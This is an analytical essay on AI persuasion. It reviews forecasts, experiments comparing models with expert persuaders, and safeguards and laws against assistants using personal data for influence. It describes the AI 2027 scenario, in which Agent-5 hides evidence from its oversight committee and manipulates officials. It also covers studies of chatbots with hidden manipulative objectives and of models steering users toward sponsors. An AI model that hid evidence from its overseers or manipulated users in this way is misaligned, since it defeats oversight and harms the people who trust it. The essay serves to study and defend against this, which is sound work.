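"Superhuman persuasion" can mean that a model persuades better than human experts on average, that it can move most people on most matters, or that it can talk nearly anyone into nearly anything. Evidence of the first ability is only weak evidence of the other two. If experts move opinion by 8 points out of 100 and a model moves it by 13, the model is superhuman in the first sense, but most people may still be on the same side of the issue as before. Such a model might be better than any salesperson at getting a borrower to take a loan she already half wants, and still be unable to talk her into giving her savings to a stranger.

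### What forecasters have claimed

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made one of the milder predictions in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and people's defences to improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at working out what is true. This outcome doesn't require a model that persuades better than experts. One of the tools he imagined only coaches a human persuader, and he thought that making requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal. Personal data matters in his account mostly because of its volume. A system with records of millions of conversations could find tactics that work on particular kinds of people, which no human has enough time or data to do.

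In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes gave odds for three more demanding abilities. She counted an ability as achieved if it would work on about half of people.

| Ability | What would count | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | Someone who knows that the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like, then trusts it above other sources for at least a few days | 15% |
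| Companion | After some months, the user is attached to the AI, which affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | The user trusts the AI's advice over their friends' and lets it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes estimated the odds that each ability would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated work, at least a year before AI systems can plan strategically over long periods. She called her estimates "very made-up numbers". The abilities would come close to persuading most people on most matters, since someone who trusts one source above all others will believe it on many subjects. Her forecast relies on knowledge of individuals and even more on time with them. The companion and assistant she describes are each tailored to one person, who uses them for months. She suggested that the most charismatic humans, given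 plenty of data about their target and plenty of time, provide a lower bound on what is possible.

In October 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Superhuman persuasion literally means only persuading better than people do, but his mention of strange outcomes suggests that he had more in mind. He didn't mention personal data.

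*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, goes much further. In it, a fictional system called Agent-5 uses its developer's Slack messages and emails to become better at office politics than any group of humans. It works out what evidence would make the oversight committee stop the project and makes sure none appears. Within months, most senior US officials treat it as a trusted adviser, and nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. It influences them by adjusting its advice and trading favours.

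Agent-5 can therefore persuade most people on most matters, at least within the small group that uses it. But it never has to persuade anyone of something they find absurd. The committee is easy to persuade because it decided months earlier that things were probably fine.

Alex Kastner's scenario gives data about individuals a larger role. In it, a company's chief executive rises to political power with the help of a superintelligent AI, which could tailor its nudges to what it has learned about each person's emotional triggers. Kastner also raises the possibility of "mind-hacking", which seems to mean being able to talk anyone into anything, but leaves it out of the story, and none of the other forecasts in this section depends on it either.

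Some people use equally dramatic language to describe much weaker results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 414* (2025) that "superpersuasion is here". He was describing an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at leading others to correct or incorrect answers. He used the word again in *Import AI 462* (2026) for a study that tested models against expert persuaders.

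### Models against experts

That study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, is the best test so far of whether models out-persuade experts. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, then chatted with a model or a person who argued for it, without being told which they were talking to.

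The human persuaders included 132 members of the public and 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 19 professional canvassers, about half of whom had held 10,000 or more such conversations, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the best of them could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political.

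| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The models were more persuasive than every group on all ten proposals. No individual debater, tournament performer or member of the public had an estimated effect larger than the models' average. Models can therefore out-persuade at least some kinds of expert in one-off text conversations about policy.

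Most of the lead seems to have come from speed. Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, with software that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and still trailed the models by 4.1 points. The researchers then made the models write messages as short as the debaters' and wait about a minute and a half before each one. Under these limits, the models tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to +1.6).

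The slowed models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

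An advantage that depends on speed might shrink in spoken conversation, because a typical reply from the models would take about two minutes to say aloud. Barnes and *AI 2027* both describe hypothetical persuasive avatars that talk to people by video. These would need some other advantage, such as charm or knowledge of the listener.

Personal data doesn't appear to explain the models' lead. The paper's main text describes instructions to persuade by providing information and mentions no participant profiles. Both the models and the human persuaders could adapt to what participants wrote. This fits the same group's earlier finding that personal data added only 0.43 points. It also means that models can beat experts without the knowledge of individuals that most of the forecasts emphasize.

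The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence relative to an unrelated chat, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants were giving away real money, but giving up part of a £1 bonus is easier than making a large donation or taking out a loan.

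The results don't show that models can persuade most people on most matters. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The models therefore failed to persuade more than half of the opponents, even though skilled debaters had picked the proposals as easy to argue.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the models' lead may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, or to experts other than debaters, such as salespeople, negotiators and politicians.

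### What scale and training would add

Larger models might be more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasiveness grew with the amount of computation used for a model's initial training on text. Across all their models, each tenfold increase went with 1.59 more points of opinion change (interval 1.07 to 2.13). If that trend continued, a model with *k* times the computation would gain

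1.59 × log₁₀(*k*) points

A hundredfold increase in computation would add about 3.2 points, and a thousandfold increase about 4.8. Adding 40 points would take about 25 tenfold increases, far more than anyone could supply. On this estimate, size alone won't produce a model that can persuade anyone of anything.

However, this estimate is a poor guide to future models. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, it added 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so greater scale may not have made these models more persuasive. Most of their sizes were also estimates made by outsiders.

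Post-training can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. A company could therefore make a model much more persuasive, perhaps unintentionally, without making it larger. The trend might also change outside the range the researchers tested, and it must eventually flatten because agreement was measured on a scale that ends at 100.

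A more direct way to make models more persuasive is to train them on whether they succeed. Researchers did this in the 2025 experiments with a reward model that picked the most promising reply at each turn, which added 2.32 points for two open models. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points on average for companies' models, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

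The researchers trained the reward model on about 56,000 conversations. Barnes calculated that a developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations, over 500 times as many. No published experiment has tried anything close to this scale. Hackenburg and colleagues did not release most of the transcripts from their 2026 study, partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their outcomes to train persuasive models.

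But more training data may not produce lasting influence. Barnes points out that asking people what they think straight after a conversation is easy, but their answers may not match what they believe or do a month later. A model trained on those answers could learn to win polite agreement. A company that can observe purchases or loan applications has better data, but only on decisions people make often enough to provide many examples.

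### How long the effects last

How long a model's influence lasts matters as much as its initial size. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models' effect had mostly faded five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The models still led the humans, but by only 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers detectably affected how people divided a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

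One study seems to show the opposite. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed half of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their judgement, and had neutral conversations about the other half. Forty-seven of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

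When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average among 26 participants rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. The paper claims that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but neither change during that time was close to statistically significant, so the results are evidence only that the shifts persisted.

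Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle of the scale when people repeat them, which may explain part of the shift. The chatbot pushed ratings in the same direction, arguing for leniency when someone had rated an act above the middle and for strictness when they had rated it below. The average rating of the control acts was already near the middle, so it wouldn't reveal this drift. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but a larger experiment that randomly assigned the chatbot's direction would be more convincing.

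Even if the moral shifts were real, they don't contradict the finding that shifts in political opinions fade, because an effect can be strong after two weeks and nearly gone after ten months. In the 2025 experiments, more than half of GPT-4o's effect had gone after one month. Shifts in moral judgements may also last longer than shifts in policy opinions, since people hear fewer arguments against their moral views in the news, but no study here compared the two over the same period.

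The fading of persuasion over time does little to protect people from a lender or a fraudster, who needs them to stay persuaded only until they sign or pay. An assistant can also renew a fading effect the next time its user opens the app. Barnes similarly argues that an AI doesn't have to win people's trust permanently if it can bring them back before the effect wears off.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

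The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. They judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker, so most propaganda and advertising changes few minds. Barnes accepts an evolutionary version of this argument. She doesn't expect a stranger to find many easy ways to manipulate people, because our ancestors gained from resisting manipulation as well as from manipulating others. She adds that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, although both parties were trying to persuade them throughout.

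This is a good argument against the possibility of an AI that can talk anyone into anything in one sitting, but a weaker one against smaller effects. Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at detecting false claims, so their vigilance did little to protect them from bad information on subjects where they had nothing to lose. They might have been more careful if their own savings had been at stake. But even vigilant people become less careful with a source they have come to trust, and a useful assistant can gain a lot of trust.

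*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* bases its argument on this kind of trust. It argues that a very capable AI would differ from a salesman because it will be in people's interest to trust the AI, and the danger is that they won't notice when some of its advice is bad. A reader of the post objected that this is a temptation to defer to a competent adviser and has little to do with persuasion.

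The objection is fair, but deference would still let an AI change what people do, and experiments with strangers can't measure deference. It also has limits, since a user who has seen an assistant give good advice about credit cards has less reason to follow its advice about whom to marry. The studies of repeated use lasted days to weeks and did not establish that growing trust makes people accept bad advice, so the companion and assistant that Barnes described remain largely untested.

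#### Many attempts and better data

An AI that fails to persuade someone can try again. Suppose an appeal persuades 5% of people on the first attempt. If each person has an independent 5% chance of agreeing on every attempt, 20 attempts will persuade 64% of people (1 − 0.95²⁰). But if 5% of people agree at once and the rest never will, 20 attempts will still persuade only 5%. Both cases would produce the same result in an experiment with one conversation per person. The truth is probably in between, since someone who has refused ten times is likely to refuse again but may agree after a better-chosen appeal or during a bad week.

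Personal data could improve those choices. The small gain in the largest experiment came from questionnaire answers about politics, and years of someone's messages would give a system much more information. Kastner's scenario relies on this difference. But steering one person towards a particular act is much harder than nudging a category of people. If 60% of anxious borrowers respond to a remark about sleeping better, a lender can profit from making it to all of them without knowing how any one of them will respond.

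Even a complete record of the borrower's life would contain only her reactions to what people said to her, not how she would have reacted to something else. The system can learn how she responds to small suggestions because it makes so many of them. It has far less evidence about decisions she makes once or twice in her life, such as leaving a partner or giving away her savings. An AI that could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything would have to predict these rare decisions.

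#### Attention and rival persuaders

A persuader also needs time with its target, and campaigns that text voters get little. AI assistants and companions avoid this problem because their users come to them. Hackenburg and colleagues also consider whether people will learn to dismiss arguments from AI, but they cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

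Rival persuaders also limit how much an AI system can persuade people. If two equally good models argue for opposite sides, their effects may partly cancel out, and friends, journalists and competing products can all contradict an assistant. That protection fails if people let one assistant decide what they read. Barnes worried that people might end up in isolated groups, each avoiding outside information for fear that somebody else's AI would manipulate them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the best models, the companies that make them can decide which positions the models will argue for.

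Limited attention and rivals matter less if an AI has to persuade only a few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues this, and its discussion identifies the heads of AI companies as the most obvious targets, since they tend to expect good results from AI and to favour what they helped create. Agent-5 gains power in much the same way. Persuading a few people seems more plausible than controlling the public, but a small average advantage doesn't guarantee success with a particular executive, who also has colleagues, competitors and a board. The more unusual the AI's request, the more of them are likely to object.

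### How developers track the risk

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in four categories, including persuasion. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 to concentrate on capabilities that could plausibly cause new, severe and measurable harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

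The effects measured so far are moderate and fade, so the decision makes some sense if the main worry is a single conversation. It makes less sense for an assistant that gains influence over months, because that harm would be gradual and hard to measure, and criteria that favour sudden, measurable harms would tend to exclude it however large it became.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. King describes how the company added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. This threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company uses experiments like its study of manipulative tactics to test models such as Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold.

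A model doesn't need to be superhuman to cross such a threshold. With only the skill of an ordinary fraudster, it could do severe harm if it talked to millions of people. A model that beat champion debaters on housing policy might do no harm. King also reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another, so no single persuasion score can show that a model is safe. The company plans to study audio, video and AI agents, and is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs.

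The threshold covers people who misuse a model, but not an assistant that gains influence without anyone intending it to. The published experiments also tested each participant in a single session and did not vary what the model knew about them. A model could look safe in these tests and still strongly influence someone who had confided in it for a year.

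## Rules and safeguards that limit the use of personal data for influence

Suppose the borrower's assistant has kept its notes about her missed rent and her sleepless night. In May she misses another payment, and at one in the morning the assistant shows her a £5,000 loan from a lender that pays for referrals. A safeguard could keep the notes from the software that chooses the offer, stop the model from exploiting them, warn the borrower, or hold the company responsible for the consequences. Researchers have tested warnings more directly than the other measures, probably because testing them doesn't require access to a company's systems.

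### Limits on the data

The simplest limit is to store less data. If the assistant deleted notes about money and mood after a few weeks, it would have trouble learning that the borrower accepts offers after bad nights, though it could still react to what she had typed that evening. Deleting notes also makes the assistant less useful, because a rule that removed the note about her missed rent might also remove the one about the end of her contract. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they restricted which memories a model could access.

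Separating assistance from advertising would disadvantage the borrower less. The model that answers her questions could read all her notes, while the software that chooses ads could read none. Utah has had a similar rule for mental health chatbots since May 2025. Suppliers may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. The law covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, so it probably doesn't apply to a general assistant, even if people tell it the same worries. OpenAI voluntarily lets users turn off ad personalization, but it can still use the current conversation to choose ads.

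Such a barrier works only if separate systems do the advising and the selling. With sponsored steering, the lender's instruction and the borrower's notes are in the same context, so the model could use a note to help her in one sentence and sell to her in the next. The evidence for barriers is also indirect, because results differ across experiments on how much personal data adds to persuasion, and none tested the timing of an offer.

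Users can also inspect and delete what an assistant has stored about them. This helps only if they look, and ChatGPT saved most of its notes without being asked. An assistant could ask before saving anything about money or mood, but this would sometimes mean interrupting a user who is upset.

### Limits on the model

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue an agenda by manipulating users psychologically or concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not have it manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency.

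Anthropic also suggests a useful test, which is whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. An assistant could easily tell the borrower that it mentioned June because her contract ends then, but it could hardly tell her that it had waited to show her the loan until she was too worried to sleep.

Models that followed these rules would resist both a sponsor's instructions and habits learned in training, but the experiments with sponsored loans and books showed that models don't follow the rules reliably. Training against the problem also has limits. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful therapy advice.

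A developer could test for this fault by asking for the same loan advice several times and changing only the saved notes. The advice should change when a note says that the borrower's income is about to stop, but it should not become more favourable to the lender when a note says that she is anxious. This test is cheap because it needs no volunteers, but it shows only what the model writes, not how people respond.

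Too strict a rule would also prevent some helpful influence. The borrower might be glad if an assistant noticed how late it was and suggested deciding in the morning. That suggestion uses her distress to influence her, so a model trained to ignore users' emotions would never make it.

### Labels, warnings and literacy

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. But there is good evidence that knowing this doesn't make the system less persuasive.

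In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to +2.0). Other studies in the survey by Noels and colleagues gave mixed results. In one, people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human author, though this rating does not measure whether their opinions changed.

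In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels for AI chatbots in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign in conversations with 1,500 British adults. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, and a third saw that label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

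| What participants saw | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew that they had talked with an AI. But participants learned from the instructions what the AI was trying to do, and this halved its effect. Disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign's methods, so it could deter honest public information campaigns as well as dishonest ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may get used to such notices, and that the accuracy of a notice depends on the honesty of the company that writes it.

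A warning can also help people even if it doesn't reveal a chatbot's particular aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reported two experiments with 3,208 Americans, each of whom talked with a model that tried to change their political views. Beforehand, some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

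In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced the model's effect by 1.8 points out of 100 (interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, which was not quite statistically significant. A longer warning that also revealed which side the model would take reduced it by 3.5 points, not significantly more than the general warning.

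Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Two possible biases, in opposite directions, add to the uncertainty. The model nearly always argued against a participant's first answer, so some of the measured change may have been the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle. If so, the warnings removed more than 48% of the real persuasion. People who had just read about manipulation may also have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had changed their minds, which would make the warnings look more effective than they were. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

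The warnings seem to have reduced AI's usefulness only slightly, since participants' general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a change that was not statistically significant. But the researchers did not test whether the warnings also led people to ignore accurate advice.

It is also unclear whether this lesson would help shoppers, since the warning and labels in the book experiment had no significant effect on people's choices. This may be because a person who is warned about political persuasion can keep their old opinion, while someone who wants a book still has to pick one from the chatbot's descriptions, and the borrower who refuses the loan still has to do something about the rent.

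#### Warnings during the conversation

Software can also warn people when a model's reply is manipulative. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, an interface flagged manipulative replies, highlighted the wording and explained the tactic and the incentive behind it. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's objective with these explanations and 15.3 points without them. Every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot, so the study can't show how often the interface would flag honest advice as manipulative.

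The results were weaker when researchers measured what people did. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or used other manipulative tactics. A separate model monitored the conversation. Immediate warnings lowered the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Neither lessons given in advance nor warnings that required a written response had a significant effect. With five groups of about 30 people, the experiment was too small to show which kind of warning works best.

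The people in this study rarely recognized manipulation, and 80% never flagged a manipulative reply. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4% of the time, yet followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. A monitor could therefore help most when an assistant seems friendly. But it would have to read everything the borrower wrote, which would create another copy of her secrets unless the monitor ran on her own device.

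### Audits and duties of loyalty

Auditors can look for patterns that no single user could see. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, undergo independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish a repository of its ads.

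The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. The Commission has not decided how far the designation covers conversations that don't involve search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. Even a complete ad repository would list only an ad's main targeting criteria and total audience, so an auditor checking whether the system shows loan ads to people when they are most vulnerable would also need records of when it showed each ad and what data it had about the person who saw it.

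A duty of loyalty would go further than an audit because it would limit how the company may use the borrower's trust. Doctors and lawyers learn damaging things about people who depend on them, and the law requires them to put those people's interests first. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold personal data, and he called these companies "information fiduciaries". Under a strong version of this duty, an assistant's owner could not use the borrower's distress against her even if she had agreed to personalized ads.

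Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users while it owes its shareholders the profits from exploiting them. Their objection is strongest for companies that depend on advertising. A duty of loyalty also requires someone to decide what is good for the user. For example, a loan that costs less than a borrower's card debts might help her, and an assistant that hid it from her because she was upset would not serve her well.

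The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, presented on 11 November 2026, includes a narrower duty. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, an AI agent that makes purchases would have to disclose if its provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest. In such cases, the agent would also have to ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, even if she had told it to buy without asking.

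The disclosure rule would make agents funded by commissions less convenient than agents funded by subscriptions, which gives companies a reason to avoid conflicts of interest. However, disclosure doesn't improve the recommendation. The rule also excludes financial services, so it would protect a user when her agent buys shoes but not when it arranges a loan.

### The law on a loan offer timed to distress

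If the borrower lived in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would limit the use of her notes. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone's life, such as their finances, health or behaviour. A company needs a legal basis for profiling and can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Since the EU's highest court ruled against Meta in 2023, consent has usually been the only realistic basis for ads that draw on so much personal data. The borrower could also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company would then have to stop.

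The GDPR's main gap in this case is consent. If she agreed to personalized ads in March, the company may be able to use her missed rent in May to target them. Her anxiety might count as health data, which generally requires explicit consent, but debt has no such protection. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. European regulators' guidelines on this rule give an example close to hers, of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees ads for high-interest loans. The rule probably wouldn't cover a single offer at an ordinary rate.

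The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans ads that use profiling with sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this ban applies to online platforms. The DSA defines these as services that store users' content and spread it to the public. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't make it an online platform. Even if the ban did apply, it would at most cover ads based on a user's anxiety, not ads based on her missed rent.

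#### The AI Act's bans

The AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. One ban, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques. It applies only if a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban, summarized in Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has a similar harm threshold.

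The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, interpret these bans fairly broadly. The first ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It could therefore cover an assistant that learned in training to exploit worried users. Significant harm can be financial, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists severity, cumulative effects and reversibility among the factors to weigh. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* gives the example of a prohibited system that targets people in low-income areas with ads for predatory financial products.

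The borrower would therefore have a strong case if the lender charged a ruinous rate, but at 14% she would struggle to show significant harm, even if the timing was cynical. The second ban may not cover her, because the Act's example of a vulnerable economic situation is extreme poverty, and she has a job and has had a bad month. She would also have to show that she wouldn't have taken the loan anyway, and only the company has the records that might prove it.

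#### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's existing consumer law fits the timing of the offer better. When authorities decide whether a sales practice is aggressive, they consider whether the trader knew of a specific misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement and exploited it. A lender that received only totals from the assistant's owner might not know about the missed rent. The owner's software would have the note, but a court would have to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

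The Digital Fairness Act would replace this law but keep most of its substance. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the new limits on personalization. Companies could not target ads at people they know to be minors or use sensitive data to target anyone. They also could not use profiling to set prices that are likely to harm people they know to be vulnerable, including because of their personal circumstances. The lender couldn't charge the borrower more because she had missed her rent, but these limits would still let it show her its usual price that night.

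Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that the Commission was earlier concerned about ads that use a consumer's "emotional or financial distress". The proposed ban on ads doesn't mention either kind of distress, so the borrower would still have to rely on the general rules about aggressive practices. But according to William Fry, the proposal's recitals extend the limits on personalized ads to product recommendations in conversation, so a company couldn't avoid the limits by putting the offer in the assistant's answer.

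The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), an industry-backed group, argues that the EU already has a mature framework for protecting vulnerable consumers and that the proposal would fragment it. Several laws do already overlap, but none clearly forbids an ordinary loan offer timed using stored information about a person's distress. In *The Digital Fairness Act*, techUK notes that the Commission hasn't clarified which misfortunes would count under the pricing rule, and expects many months of negotiation. As of early December 2026, the proposal had no legal force.

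#### Britain, the United States and China

The borrower lives in Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Britain's current rules on unfair commercial practices have applied since April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover, according to techUK. British financial regulation may protect her more. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires lenders to act in good faith and avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. It binds the assistant's owner too, but only if introducing her to the lender counts as a regulated activity.

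In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Federal consumer finance law comes closer to imposing a duty of loyalty. It bans "abusive" practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of consumers who can't protect their own interests or who reasonably rely on a company to act in their interests. The reliance provision fits a trusted AI assistant well, but the ban applies only to financial companies and their service providers, and it exempts businesses that merely sell advertising space. If an assistant showed a user a loan ad, its owner would claim this exemption, and the borrower could reply that the owner's software had also chosen to target her and when to show her the ad.

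State laws on chatbots mostly address dangers other than the use of personal data for influence. California and New York require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Texas bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. None of these rules would stop a chatbot from using personal data to tailor a loan offer.

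China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from using algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from passing records of users' conversations to third parties without consent. The draft applied to services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. A companion app that offered a user a loan would be covered, but an assistant that made the same offer in a neutral tone might not be.
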